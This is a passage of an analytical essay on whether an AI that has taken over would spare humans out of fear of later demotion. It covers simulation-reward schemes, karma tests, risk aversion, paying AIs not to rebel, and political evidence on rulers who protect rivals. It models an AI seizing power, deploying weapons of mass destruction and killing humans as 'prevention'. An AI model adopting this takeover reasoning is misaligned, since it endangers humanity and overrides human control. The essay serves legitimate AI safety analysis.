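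In the comments on Matolcsi's essay, Habryka argued more generally that the plan multiplies whatever chance humans have of solving the alignment problem but can't replace it, because all the rewards come from worlds where humans have solved it. In his view, the plan also gives people today little reason to do anything different.

### Too many kinds of AI

Soares's remaining objection was that the survivors would not know which AI to reward. Some AIs would make paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and it would be hard to work out which kind had killed everyone in a given branch. One commenter supposed that describing an AI's goals took 100 bits of information. That allows for 2¹⁰⁰ possible AIs, or about 10³⁰, far too many for any civilization to reward.

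The simulators can let one AI develop, see what it wants and reward it accordingly, so they don't have to reward every possible AI. As Matolcsi explained, simulators in different successful branches would draw different AIs at random. An AI of a kind that takes over one failed branch in 10³⁰ would also receive about one reward in 10³⁰. Its sacrifice and its reward would be equally rare, so the number of possible goals doesn't affect how they compare.

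Soares later withdrew one part of his case, the argument that simulators could not direct their rewards accurately enough to AIs that really come into existence. In a private discussion about a possible bet, Matolcsi persuaded him that they could, for example by waiting until real aliens in the simulators' territory were about to launch a dangerous AI, and then testing that AI.

Soares still thought the plan amounted to selling humans to aliens. The aliens could skip the test, introduce themselves to the AI and buy its humans for more than it had cost to keep them. He expected the result to be strange, since many buyers would follow their own whims. The sale also might not keep anyone on Earth alive, because if the buyers would accept recordings of human brains, the AI could store those and use the planet for something else.

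An AI convinced by the simulation argument might still kill many people on its way to power. Matolcsi admitted that an AI racing against rivals would use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning. Using them would lose the AI part of its ten-planet reward if it was in a simulation, but would improve its chance of gaining a universe if it was not.

### Karma tests

If humans lose nearly every time, a smart enough AI could calculate this and conclude that there are no successful humans to simulate it. A forum post from April 2025, *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations*, proposes giving the AI a reason to distrust that calculation.

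Simulators can't make two and two equal five, but they could edit the minds of everyone in a simulation so that nobody noticed certain truths of mathematics, and adjust what people observed so that false claims seemed to work. If somebody found a contradiction, the simulators could rewind the simulation and edit it again. They would be most interested in what the post calls "kingmaker logic", the facts that determine what kind of agent ends up ruling a universe. In one simulation, creatures like pigs might build a civilization. In another, a group of old women might rule through magic and have what looked to them like proof that magic must exist.

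The rulers of such a world would believe that nobody could be stronger than them unless logic itself were different. The simulators would watch how the rulers treated everyone weaker, and would give kind rulers more resources in the outside world than cruel ones. The simulators would avoid harsh punishments because they might be in a test themselves.

If people intended to run such tests one day, a real AI could never completely rule out being in one. The author expects the AI to consider this very unlikely, but hopes the possibility would be enough for it to spend one billionth of the universe on kindness to humans.

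Unlike Matolcsi's plan, this one rewards kindness to all weaker agents, so it comes closer to the rule Vinge attributed to Good, and the AI wouldn't have to guess that its simulators were human. One commenter replied that a civilization that had already solved the alignment problem would have no reason to run such tests. The author answered that any group afraid of completely losing a conflict might want to run them.

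Matolcsi also commented on the post, and thought the AI would have trouble working out what its simulators wanted. Once it doubted even logic, it would have little reason to choose kindness to existing agents over countless alternatives. The simulators might be crystal people who care about rocks, or they might want the AI to create new agents instead of sparing existing ones.

The author replied that the universe has room for every weaker agent, and that evolution makes it unlikely that many beings want others to suffer. Matolcsi pointed out that beings from a world with different logic might not be products of evolution, so he had no idea how many of them would enjoy torture. He still thought people should eventually try such trades, but he saw a decent chance that they would not work at all and preferred to begin with worlds much more like ours.

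### Tiny probabilities and incompatible demands

As with any other stronger agent, responsiveness is f − g, here the chance that a simulator rewards only sparing humans minus the chance that it rewards only the opposite. Measure the reward R and the cost share c as fractions of the universe that the AI believes it controls. With linear utility, the AI should spare humans if

z·(f − g)·R > (1 − z)·c.

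If the reward is a thousand times the size of the AI's universe and kindness uses up a billionth of that universe, the AI should be kind when z·(f − g) is greater than about one in a trillion. But the AI could not determine from any observation whether a difference that small was positive or negative.

Larger rewards make this worse. The karma post suggests that a kind AI might gain a googolplex times more paperclips. A googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros, and a googolplex is a one followed by a googol zeros. When R is that large, the decision depends only on the sign of f − g, not on the size of z or what the AI gives up by being kind. A rival story with a larger reward could then reverse the decision.

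Philosophers call a similar problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward, but offers no evidence. If you multiply the probability by the payoff, you hand over the wallet. Lao Mein, a commenter on Matolcsi's essay, argued that an AI open to such appeals would never take over the world, because others would learn to exploit it first. This objection is stronger against karma tests than against Matolcsi's plan, which offers a moderate reward and doesn't need z to be tiny. In his original example, the threshold is 1/11.

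An AI could protect itself by ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff, but the result would depend on how it divided up the possibilities. Suppose the danger from aliens is a constant one in a billion a year, which makes it almost certain to strike eventually. An AI with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore that danger if it considered each year separately, but not if it considered all the years together.

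Two better questions are whether any evidence favors one demand over its rivals, and whether the AI can satisfy several at once. Sparing humans does fairly well on both. The AI can see that humans exist and want to live, and that a few of them say they would pay to rescue people in other worlds. It has presumably met nobody who would pay it to kill humans. Leaving Earth alone also uses so little of the universe that it conflicts with few demands except those about Earth itself.

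Still, the evidence is thin, and people don't usually act on similar evidence. A commenter, TsviBT, suggested that humans should avoid offending a "Corvid-god", since the descendants of crows in another world might be running simulations of ours. Matolcsi agreed that people should treat animals well, but doubted that many simulators would test how primates treat crows. He thinks we are quite likely living in a simulation, but could find nothing to do differently as a result. Unlike the AI in his proposal, he had no clear guess about what the simulators might want beyond ordinary morality.

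## How attitudes to risk change the answer

Many of the calculations so far assume that a demoted AI keeps a fifth of all resources, but a stronger agent could be much less generous. On the most literal reading of the Meta-Golden Rule, the stronger agent would treat the AI exactly as the AI had treated those weaker than itself. An AI that had left humans a billionth of all resources would then keep a billionth. An AI with linear utility would reject that arrangement.

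### An exchange of equal shares

Suppose the AI makes a one-time sacrifice of a share c, and a merciful stronger agent later leaves it the same share. Then s equals c, and the linear test, m·s > c, becomes

m·c > c, or m > 1.

No AI can meet this condition, because p, q and D are each at most 1, so their product is also at most 1. Even an AI that expected to lose power tomorrow, and knew that mercy depended entirely on its own conduct, would only break even.

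The tiny amount the AI gives up by sparing humans makes no difference here, because c appears on both sides and cancels. The earlier threshold of one in 12 billion was so low only because the AI expected to get back 12 billion times what it gave up.

With linear utility, then, the AI must get back more than it gave up. If the stronger agent leaves it k times the share it left to humans, the effective chance m must exceed 1/k, so a hundredfold return requires m above 1%. The AI can also get back more if the same share is taken from a larger total. Suppose an AI confined to the solar system leaves Earth its sunlight, and loses power only after spreading to a thousand similar stars. The same fraction of a thousand stars is worth a thousand times as much, so m need only exceed 0.1%. This growth doesn't lower the required chance if sparing humans delays the AI's expansion, because estimates of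 the loss from delay already count everything the AI will ever reach. A long life after demotion can also lower it, if the AI gives up its share year by year and the stronger agent's mercy lasts.

### How risk aversion lowers the threshold

A risk-averse AI can accept an exchange of equal shares. With s equal to c, the basic test becomes

m > [u(1) − u(1 − c)] / [u(c) − u(0)].

The fraction divides what a share c is worth to an AI that has everything by what the same share is worth to an AI that has nothing.

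With the square-root utility from the earlier coin-flip example, u(w) = √w, the numerator is about c/2 for small c and the denominator is √c, so the AI should protect the weak if m is greater than about √c/2. When c is one billionth, the threshold is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 63,000. A smaller c does lower the threshold for this AI, by a factor of 10 when c falls by a factor of 100.

Other AIs might be nearly satisfied once they had enough. Economists often describe such an agent with the function u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw), which has a ceiling that extra resources can never push it past. The number a sets how quickly the AI approaches the ceiling. If a is 10, a tenth of everything gives the AI 63% of the utility of having it all. If a is 1, a tenth gives it only 15%. Putting this function into the test gives

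m > e^(−a)·(e^(ac) − 1) / (1 − e^(−ac)) = e^(−a(1 − c)).

As c shrinks, the threshold approaches the value of the AI's last unit of resources divided by the value of its first. For this function that ratio is e^(−a), so for small c the threshold is about 0.37 when a is 1 and 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ when a is 10, and reducing c further hardly changes it. The ratio is 1 for linear utility and zero for the square root, where the first tiny amount of resources is worth far more per unit than any later one.

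The effective chance that each AI would need, if it got back only what it gave, is:

| Utility function | Leaving a billionth | Leaving 1% | Leaving 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |
| Square root | 0.0016% | 5% | 24% |
| Ceiling, a = 1 | 37% | 37% | 45% |
| Ceiling, a = 10 | 0.0045% | 0.005% | 0.03% |

Mild risk aversion may not be enough to make a dominant AI protect the weak. An AI with a = 1 would let humans die unless it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that sparing them would save it. The square-root AI would very readily give humans a billionth of everything, but it would need a much higher chance of being saved to give them a larger share. The AI with a = 10 would leave humans a fifth of everything for a one-in-3,000 chance that doing so would save it.

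A danger of 0.1% a year, a discount rate of 1% and a responsiveness of one-fifth together give an effective chance of 1.8%. That is enough for the square-root AI to leave humans a billionth but not 1%, and enough for the AI with a = 10 to leave them a fifth. If aliens were the only danger, at one in a billion a year, the effective chance would be 2 × 10⁻⁸, and none of these AIs would leave humans even a billionth. An AI with a ceiling would need an a of about 18 to leave them that much.

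Humans seem to be more risk-averse than the square root suggests. Economists measure this with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for linear utility and 0.5 for the square root. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, note that the index is usually above 1 for people and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. At 1 or more, the standard formula makes losing everything infinitely bad, so any chance of mercy would justify protecting the weak. This can't be taken literally, because the AI would then give up almost everything it had for a one-in-a-googol chance of mercy. But if an AI with an index of 1.4 would keep half a billionth of everything even without mercy, and a full billionth with it, the threshold is about 3 × 10⁻¹³. The danger from aliens alone would exceed that.

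Risk aversion does much less to make an impatient AI willing to wait. An AI that gives up a billionth of its resources loses the part it values least, but a month's delay postpones nearly everything, including the part it values most. At a discount rate of 1%, the delay reduces the AI's expected utility by about 0.083%, whatever the shape of its utility function. With an effective chance of 1.8%, a linear AI would accept the delay only if it expected to keep at least 4.6% of everything after demotion. The square-root AI would need 0.2%, and the AI with a = 10 about 0.5%. These shares are modest, but far larger than the share it would have left to humans.

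### Choosing how much to leave

The AI need not treat c as fixed. If a stronger agent would match whatever share the AI left to the weak, the AI could choose the share that gave it the highest expected utility. With linear utility the best choice is zero for any m below 1. The square-root AI maximizes √(1 − c) + m·√c, and the best share is

c = m² / (1 + m²).

At an effective chance of 1%, it leaves one ten-thousandth of everything, and at 10% it leaves about 1%. For an AI with a ceiling, the best share to leave is ½(1 + ln m / a), or zero if this is negative, where m is the effective chance. With a = 10 and an effective chance of 1%, the share is 27%.

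This is one way the demotion argument could support giving humans more than survival. An AI that is nearly satisfied with a quarter of the universe would share far more than people need to stay alive, on any estimate. But this depends on a stronger agent that measures the AI's generosity and matches it. If the stronger agent would show mercy to any AI that had kept humans alive, the AI would leave them only the minimum.

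Agents can also agree to share before anyone is dominant. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could promise each other that whoever wins a race to superintelligence will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. They think both might accept because each would value a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources more than a 20% chance of having everything. An agent with linear utility would value the two options equally, but the square-root agent values the guaranteed 20% as much as a 45% chance of everything, and the agent with a = 10 values it as much as an 86% chance.

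MacAskill and Moorhouse say that once one side has won, it no longer has an incentive to share. According to the demotion argument, the win may be temporary, so the winner still doesn't know whether it will end up among the strong or the weak. But its odds of ending up strong are much better than they were before the race, so it needs to be more risk-averse to make the same promise.

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who didn't know their place in society should choose the rules that give the highest average utility across all the places they might occupy. The philosopher John Rawls thought they should make the worst place as good as possible. The basic test is closer to Harsanyi's view, because it weights each outcome by its probability. An AI that looked only at the worst case would ignore how unlikely demotion was. If a stronger agent were certain to treat it as it had treated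 the weak, the AI would leave the weak half of everything. But if a stronger agent might destroy it however it behaved, its worst case would always be the same, so it would have no reason to protect anyone.

### Deals with an AI that might lose

The function with a ceiling also appears in a proposal for paying AIs not to rebel. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers an AI whose utility is 1 − e^(−0.01w), where w is its wealth in dollars. Rebellion gives it a 50% chance of taking everything and otherwise leaves it with nothing. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay what they promised. A payment of x dollars is enough if

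0.51·(1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5,

which means that x must be more than about $393. The AI therefore prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe.

A linear AI facing the same choice would demand 98% of everything, and the square-root AI would demand 96%. Yet the square-root AI would spare humans for a one-in-63,000 chance of getting back a billionth of everything. It would accept so much less because protecting humans takes only a tiny fraction of what it has already won, while accepting the payment means giving up its whole chance of winning. The demotion argument can therefore work on an AI that is much less risk-averse than the payment scheme requires.

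The payment scheme also fails if the AI is nearly certain of winning. Let P be the chance that humans pay and S the chance that rebellion succeeds. The required payment is ln[P/(P − S)]/0.01 dollars, which grows without limit as S approaches P. If S is larger than P, no payment is enough. An AI that was 99.9% sure of winning would therefore accept the deal only if it were even surer that humans would pay. For this reason *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends the scheme mainly for earlier and less powerful AIs, which might suspect that an apparent chance to take over was a test.

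The demotion argument doesn't have this limit, because a dominant AI has already won. Its limit is that the AI must doubt that it will stay in power, though that doubt can be very slight. With a = 10, a responsiveness of one-fifth and no discounting, an AI would leave humans a billionth if it thought its chance of ever being demoted was more than 0.023%.

Another advantage of a ceiling on utility is that, according to the proposal, outsiders would find it hard to bribe such an AI away from its developers. If the AI trusted an outsider's promise even slightly less than the developers', it would choose the developers' $394 over the outsider's offer of the universe. Similarly, the promise of a googolplex of paperclips for passing a test in a simulation would sway it hardly more than the promise of a good living. It would compare how likely the rewards were, so a larger prize alone would no longer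 be enough to change its choice.

### Resources that a stronger agent cannot reach

The thresholds above assume that a demoted AI without mercy has nothing. Suppose instead that it has a hidden reserve worth a fraction b of everything else it owns, which no stronger agent can find. The reserve makes mercy less valuable to the square-root AI. If c is much smaller than b, its threshold rises to about

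√[b / (1 + b)].

A reserve of one millionth raises the threshold for leaving humans a billionth from 0.0016% to 0.1%. The threshold rises much further if the AI also values what copies of itself own in places the stronger agent can't reach. It is 71% if those copies own as much as the AI does, and 95% if they own nine times as much, in which case the AI behaves almost as if it had linear utility. An AI spread across many regions, each safe from whatever threatened the others, might therefore have little reason to show mercy in any one of them.

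The reserve does not change the threshold for an AI whose utility is 1 − e^(−aw), because adding the same amount to every outcome multiplies both sides of the test by the same number. *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends this function partly because an AI that takes the same bets with $1 as with $1 million will not become more willing to rebel as it gets richer. Most people's willingness to take bets does depend on their wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that as people grow richer, they spend a larger fraction of their wealth on avoiding catastrophic losses.

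### When only total control will do

Some goals give an AI the opposite attitude. Suppose it wants to prevent anyone anywhere from ever building a certain kind of machine. Controlling half the universe would help little, because someone could build the machine in the other half. Its utility would stay low until it controlled nearly everything and then rise steeply.

A simple example is u(w) = w¹⁰⁰. An AI with 99% of everything has only 37% of the utility it would have with all of it. Leaving humans a billionth lowers its utility by only one ten-millionth, but if a stronger agent let it keep a fifth of everything, its utility would be only about 10⁻⁷⁰. No effective chance could make the exchange worthwhile, because being spared is worth far less to the AI than the billionth it gives up.

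A utility function that curves more gently does less to weaken the case for protecting humans. With u(w) = w², an AI that could expect to keep a fifth of everything would leave humans a billionth if the effective chance were above one in 20 million. That is ten times the threshold for linear utility but still very low. The AI would never accept an exchange of equal shares.

Even an AI with modest goals could behave this way during a war. If the winner took everything, resources would be nearly worthless to a side that was bound to lose and extremely valuable to one that was close to winning. An AI content with a single galaxy might still refuse to give up anything until it was sure that no rival could take that galaxy.

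### Threats

Risk aversion makes an AI more willing to protect the weak as insurance against losing power, but it also makes the AI easier to threaten. Suppose a rival announces that if it ever gains the upper hand, it will destroy the AI unless the AI has killed all humans first. Because a risk-averse AI cares a great deal about not being left with nothing, it might pay attention to this threat just as it would to a hope of mercy.

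Whether the AI would obey a rival's threat depends on how much obeying would raise its chance of survival. It has no reason to obey a rival that would destroy it anyway, or one that couldn't tell whether it had obeyed. But a threat from a known rival may be more definite than the hope that some unknown agent will one day reward kindness. If obeying would raise the AI's chance of survival by more than m, it would obey. Killing everyone would take too few of its resources to deter it.

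Fear has a stronger effect if the AI considers some outcomes worse than having nothing. In an appendix, *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to. Its utility is 1 − e^(−0.01n), where n is the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. Utility can never rise above 1, but 2,000 red paperclips bring it down to about minus 485 million. The AI would therefore give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome.

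The appendix argues that an AI like this would usually prefer to soften catastrophes rather than seize power to rule them all out, because the first few blue paperclips in a terrible world are almost as good for it as preventing that world altogether. In one example, it prefers a 10.2% chance of softening a catastrophe to a 10% chance of preventing it. This favors the demotion argument, since mercy from a stronger agent also softens a disaster without preventing it. But whether risk aversion protects the weak also depends on which outcomes the AI fears. The paper warns that a very risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct, to guard against a small risk of something even worse for humans.

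### Whether risk aversion also favors prevention

A linear AI would usually put prevention ahead of self-insurance such as sparing the weak, but risk aversion narrows the gap. If q and s are both one-fifth, sparing the weak recovers 4% of the loss from demotion for a linear AI, 9% for the square-root AI and 17% for the AI with a = 10. For the AI with a = 10, sparing the weak is worth as much as lowering the chance of demotion from 10% to 8.3%.

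Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that greater risk aversion increases spending on self-insurance but does not necessarily increase spending on prevention. Gollier, Hammitt and Treich (2013), in *Risk and choice*, explain that this is because prevention can fail. Someone who pays for a burglar alarm and is robbed anyway ends up poorer than someone who was robbed without one.

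Peter (2024) illustrates this in *The economics of self-protection* with a person who has 200, faces a 65% chance of losing 100, and can pay 30 to lower that chance to 35%. Average wealth is 135 either way, so a person with linear utility is indifferent between paying and not paying. But paying lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70. With square-root utility, it reduces expected utility from 11.45 to 11.40, so the person declines.

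This result has limited relevance to a dominant AI. Peter reports that greater risk aversion does increase prevention when the loss is unlikely enough, and an AI may think demotion is very unlikely. The result also depends on the agent having something left after the loss, because only then can wasted spending on prevention make its position worse. An AI that would be shown no mercy would lose everything whether or not it had spent a tenth of its resources on defenses. A risk-averse AI in that position would therefore spend more on both prevention and insurance.

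That creates a difficulty if humans are themselves a danger, because killing them is then a kind of prevention. On the same assumptions as before, with p for the danger from everyone else and h for the extra danger from living humans, and with u(0) set to zero and c negligible, sparing them is worthwhile only if

h / (p + h) < q·u(s) / u(1).

If q and s are both 20%, humans may account for up to 4% of the total danger with linear utility, 9% with square-root utility and 17% with a = 10. No amount of risk aversion can raise the limit above q.

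The limit is far stricter in an exchange of equal shares. An AI with a = 10 that expected to get back only a billionth would kill humans if they accounted for more than two billionths of the danger. If guards reduced the danger from humans to one in a billion, as Christiano thought possible, this AI would spare them only if it saw more than a 50% chance of losing power to someone else. The square-root AI, which gets much more out of a billionth, would need only about a 0.024% chance. Risk aversion makes the AI care less about the last billionth of its resources, but humans who might overthrow it put all its resources at risk.

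## Whether human rulers who expect to lose power protect the weak

Governments regularly face a choice like the dominant AI's. A party in office can badly harm its opponents, but in a working democracy it can expect to be in opposition itself before long. Since the 1970s, scholars have studied how rulers behave in this position, whereas nobody can observe how aliens or simulators treat the weak.

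### Courts as insurance

Much of this research concerns why governments tolerate independent courts, which can strike down their laws and convict their ministers. According to the "insurance" theory, governments do so because they expect to lose an election one day. Once they are out of power and need protection, the courts that restrained them will also restrain their successors.

*Judicial Independence across Democratic Regimes* (Aydın 2013) reviews several versions of the theory. J. Mark Ramseyer argued that politicians who tolerate independent judges accept less influence in office in exchange for more out of office. Tom Ginsburg added that a party confident of winning the next election has little reason to strengthen the courts. Jodi Finkel applied this to Mexico, where the party that had governed for decades gave the Supreme Court new powers in 1994. Finkel argued that the party did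 this because it feared losing power, which happened six years later.

*When the Devil Turns …* (Stephenson 2003) turns the idea into a formal model. In the model, rival parties keep supporting independent courts only if elections are competitive enough, judges are moderate enough, and the parties are risk-averse and care about the future. These conditions closely match the basic test, since competitive elections raise p, moderate judges keep c low, and concern for the future raises D. Stephenson's preliminary study of 159 countries supported the model's main predictions.

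Rulers can also get some idea of q, the responsiveness, from what happened to their predecessors. Epperly (2013), in *The Provision of Insurance?*, used data on the fate of former leaders and found that they were much less likely to be punished after leaving office where courts were more independent. A dominant AI would have no such record from which to judge q.

### Parties that take turns in office

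Courts are only one way to protect an opposition. In *The dynamics of political compromise* (2000), Avinash Dixit, Gene Grossman and Faruk Gul asked why a ruling party would share anything if nobody can force it to. In their model, the party in power decides in every period how to split a fixed amount of resources between itself and the other party. The parties' political strength rises and falls at random.

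A simpler version, in which a party is either in or out of office, shows the main trade-off. Suppose the ruling party loses office with probability λ each year and gives each year δ times the weight of the one before. It can leave the opposition a share x and expect the same share when it is out of office. If it ever takes everything, each party will take everything whenever it rules from then on.

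For every year the ruling party can expect to spend in office, it can expect to spend m years in opposition, where both are discounted and

m = δλ / (1 − δ + δλ).

Sharing lowers its utility from u(1) to u(1 − x) in office and raises it from u(0) to u(x) in opposition. It should therefore share if

m·[u(x) − u(0)] > u(1) − u(1 − x).

This is the basic test for an exchange of equal shares. Here q equals 1, because a party that takes everything is certain to get nothing when its opponent returns to office. As before, parties with linear utility never share, which is consistent with Stephenson's condition that the parties be risk-averse.

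Two parties with square-root utility can sustain an equal split if m is at least 0.41. For a patient ruling party (δ = 0.95), this requires at least a 3.7% chance of losing office each year, so it will share even if it expects to govern for decades. An impatient party (δ = 0.8) needs a chance of about 18%, so it will share only if it expects to lose office soon.

In the full model, a ruling party's share depends on its current strength and on whether it has been stronger since it last took office. This is probably because a very strong party has more to gain by taking everything, so the opposition must concede more to preserve the bargain, and the ruling party keeps some of that concession as it weakens.

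Dixit and his coauthors also found that requiring a supermajority, which is meant to restrain the ruling party, can lead to less compromise. The simpler version suggests one way that limits on power can have this effect. If the constitution guarantees the opposition a tenth of all resources, losing office is less frightening, and the value of m needed for an equal split rises from 0.41 to 0.62. The ruling party then has less reason to offer more than the guaranteed minimum, much as an AI with a hidden reserve has less to gain from mercy.

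### Secure rulers and insecure ones

Mancur Olson argued that a ruler who expects to stay in power treats subjects better than one who expects to leave, and Thompson applied this argument to AI. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2011), in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, reached the opposite conclusion for groups that take turns ruling.

In one model, every group works, and the group in power divides the total output. If it keeps everything, the other groups stop working, so it has only its own output while it rules and gets nothing once it loses power. The longer it expects to rule, the less it has to fear this punishment, so long-lasting power makes a fair division harder to sustain. Olson's argument assumes that a ruler can gain from good behavior only while in office, but in this model a group that shared keeps receiving its share after it leaves power.

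Acemoglu and colleagues simulated two groups, setting the level of patience so that only one fully efficient arrangement, an equal division, could last if the ruling group had a 90% chance of keeping power each period. When the chance was 60%, some unequal divisions could last too. Before knowing who would rule first, both groups would prefer the 60% chance. A group already in power may not, so Acemoglu and colleagues saw no strong reason for societies to move toward frequent changes of power.

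A dominant AI would be far more secure than any ruling party. With δ at 0.95, m is 0.88 when the yearly chance of losing power is 40%, but only about 0.02 when it is 0.1%. Thompson's patient AI might still spare people to tax them. But if it had no use for their labor, security would make it less willing to share.

Patience may not always help compromise last. *On Dynamic Compromise* (Bowen and Zahran, 2009) models a legislature that repeatedly divides up resources, and describes a form of compromise that can last only if the legislators discount the future neither too little nor too much.

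### Evidence from democracies and dictatorships

The theory predicts that courts will be more independent where rulers are less secure. Hanssen (2004), in *Is There a Politically Optimal Level of Judicial Independence?*, tested this on the American states and found that the states with the tightest competition between parties had the institutions that best protect judges' independence.

Berkowitz and Clay objected that states rarely change how judges keep their seats, partly because doing so often means amending their constitutions. When states did make changes, lobbying by outside groups such as the American Bar Association seems to have been the main cause. If so, legislators' worries about the next election may have had little to do with this pattern.

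Most tests measure only how likely rulers are to lose office. *The Demand for Insurance* (Epperly and Zeng, 2024) also measures how much rulers stand to suffer if they lose it. It multiplies a measure of the opposition's strength in the legislature by one plus the share of a country's earlier postwar leaders who had faced prison, exile or violent death after leaving office. In 1970 that share was over 60% in Venezuela and zero in India.

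Epperly and Zeng compared this measure with judicial independence in 85 democracies between 1960 and 2006. The two rose together, even after the researchers allowed for lasting differences between countries. But independent courts also make punishment less likely, so each could affect the other. The researchers therefore used only the part of the measure they could predict from a country's oil production, which helps governments stay in office, and from the fate of leaders in neighboring countries.

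By that estimate, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the measure raises judicial independence by one standard deviation. The paper compares this to the change in Botswana between the late 1970s and the mid-2000s. This is the best evidence that fear of losing office makes elected governments more willing to accept restraint. But it assumes that oil affects courts only by making governments more secure, which is doubtful, since a government with oil money also has less need to reassure investors that its courts are fair.

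Dictators often have more to fear from losing power than elected leaders do, but the risk of losing it seems to have a much weaker effect on judicial independence under them. In *The “Case” for Independent Courts*, Davis (2024) estimated each regime's risk of collapse from the leader's age, civil unrest and economic crises, and compared it with judicial independence in 2,212 country-years between 1960 and 2010. A one-unit increase in estimated risk was associated with a 0.015 increase in independence, on a scale from 0 to 1. About 15 more years under the same leader was associated with an equal increase, although a long time in office would normally suggest that a leader is secure.

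Courts may also become independent without any ruler wanting insurance. Boston and colleagues (2023) argue in *Political competition and judicial independence* that when many parties compete for seats, legislators struggle to pass laws and courts step in. In their model, this happens regardless of how likely the government is to lose power. A correlation between competition and independent courts therefore doesn't by itself show that rulers protect their opponents out of self-interest.

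### When fear leads to repression

A ruler who fears losing an election can also use the courts to win it. Popova (2010), in *Political Competition as an Obstacle to Judicial Independence in Electoral Democracies*, studied court cases over who could stand for parliament in Russia and Ukraine in the early 2000s. At least 134 candidates in Ukraine and 118 in Russia went to court to defend their own registration or challenge an opponent's. Ukraine had more competitive elections but less independent courts, the opposite of what the insurance theory predicts.

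Popova argues that competition gives an insecure government more to gain from obedient judges and makes more court cases matter to it, but doesn't make judges any harder to pressure. A government sure of winning has less need to strike candidates off the ballot.

Aydın found both patterns in a study of 97 democracies between 2000 and 2008, using experts' ratings of judicial independence on a scale from 0 to 10. For a typical country with weak civil liberties, going from the least to the most political competition lowered the predicted rating from about 6 to 2. For one with strong civil liberties, it raised the rating from about 4 to 7. For countries in between, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Aydın compared countries rather than following changes over time, and acknowledged that independent courts might themselves affect the level of democracy.

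A rough calculation shows why fear of losing power can lead one ruler to leave independent courts alone and another to take control of them. Suppose a ruler has a 50% chance of losing office and values staying in power at 100, a safe retirement at 60 and prison at zero. If independent courts would keep a fallen ruler out of prison 90% of the time, leaving them alone is worth 50 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 60, or 77. A ruler who takes control of the courts loses that protection, so the takeover is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of staying in power from 50% to more than 77%.

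Suppose the next government would probably replace the judges anyway, so that independent courts would protect a fallen ruler only 20% of the time. Leaving the courts alone is then worth 56, and controlling them is better for the ruler if it raises the chance of staying in power by just over six percentage points. Where parties depend on a single leader and have little money, one ruling can raise it that much. Turkey's Constitutional Court closed three parties in the 2000s alone.

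Public anger can make repression less attractive to rulers, though they don't always anticipate it. In 2004 opponents of Ecuador's president, Lucio Gutiérrez, tried to impeach him. He and his allies in Congress then replaced 27 of the 31 Supreme Court judges. Riots followed after the new judges dropped corruption charges against two former presidents, and Congress removed Gutiérrez from office.

Well-established institutions don't entirely prevent this behavior. Sopko (2026), in *Gerryshopping*, describes how US state legislatures redesign courts to get the rulings they want. For example, they may change which judges hear certain cases so that their laws are less likely to face serious review, even after they lose their majority. This is also a kind of insurance, but it protects the majority's own policies and leaves its opponents worse off.

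Rulers are therefore more likely to repress people when doing so would greatly improve their chance of staying in power, when nobody can punish them for it, and when they have little hope of mercy from a successor. At least the second condition would hold for a dominant AI. The first would hold only if much of the threat to the AI's power came from humans, so Popova's evidence applies mainly to an AI that might lose power to the people it could repress.

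### Protecting rivals and protecting everyone else

In all of this evidence, a ruling party protects the people who may govern next and who can protect it in return. The AI case is different because the demotion argument requires an AI to protect humans so that some third party will spare it. Even the strongest findings on courts therefore show mainly that rulers will cooperate with rivals they expect to face again.

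Rivals can also make peace at the expense of people who have no prospect of ruling. After the disputed US presidential election of 1876, Democrats let the Republican candidate take office, and he withdrew the troops guarding the last Republican state governments in the South. Over the following decades, the two parties alternated in the White House while Black southerners lost most of their political rights.

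Dictatorships are somewhat closer to the AI's situation. A dictator is more likely to fall to a coup or an uprising than to an election, so the next ruler may well be a general rather than one of the dissidents whom an independent court protects today. The small effect that Davis found may therefore be a better guide than the large one that Epperly and Zeng found in democracies. But even a dictator hopes to be protected by an existing court, which might survive the change of government, while an AI would have no such court to protect it from a stronger agent.

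A closer parallel comes from imperial China. Between 220 and 557, six dynasties in succession began when a powerful minister or general forced the reigning emperor to abdicate. The fallen emperor had little to offer in return for his life, and the founder could not know who would one day overthrow his own descendants. This resembles the chain of civilizations, in which each is judged by the next:

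| Dynasty and year founded | What its founder did with the emperor he replaced | What happened to its own last emperor |
|---|---|---|
| Wei, 220 | Spared him | Spared |
| Jin, 266 | Spared him | Killed |
| Liu Song, 420 | Had him killed | Killed |
| Qi, 479 | Had him killed | Killed |
| Liang, 502 | Had him killed | Killed |
| Chen, 557 | Had him killed | Spared |

In four of the six cases, the dynasty's last emperor was treated the way its founder had treated the emperor he replaced. At least one usurper's side remembered this. According to the traditional histories, the last Liu Song emperor, still a boy, asked in 479 whether he was about to die. A general told him that he was only moving to another palace and that the boy's own family had done the same to the Jin, but the boy was dead within weeks.

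Still, the last Jin emperor was killed even though the founder of his dynasty had spared the emperor he replaced, and the last Chen emperor lived despite his founder's having killed a predecessor. The four matches could also reflect a change of custom, in which early founders spared their predecessors and later ones killed them, regardless of what those families had done. Founders also had a practical reason to kill, since rebels could rally around a living former emperor. And sparing him meant sparing one man and perhaps his relatives, whereas a dominant AI would have to decide about a whole species.

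## Which AI motivations would meet the conditions

Nearly all human rulers want to stay alive and keep something for their families, but a dominant AI might want neither. Two AIs facing the same risk of losing power could therefore treat humans very differently, depending on their goals.

### Seven kinds of AI

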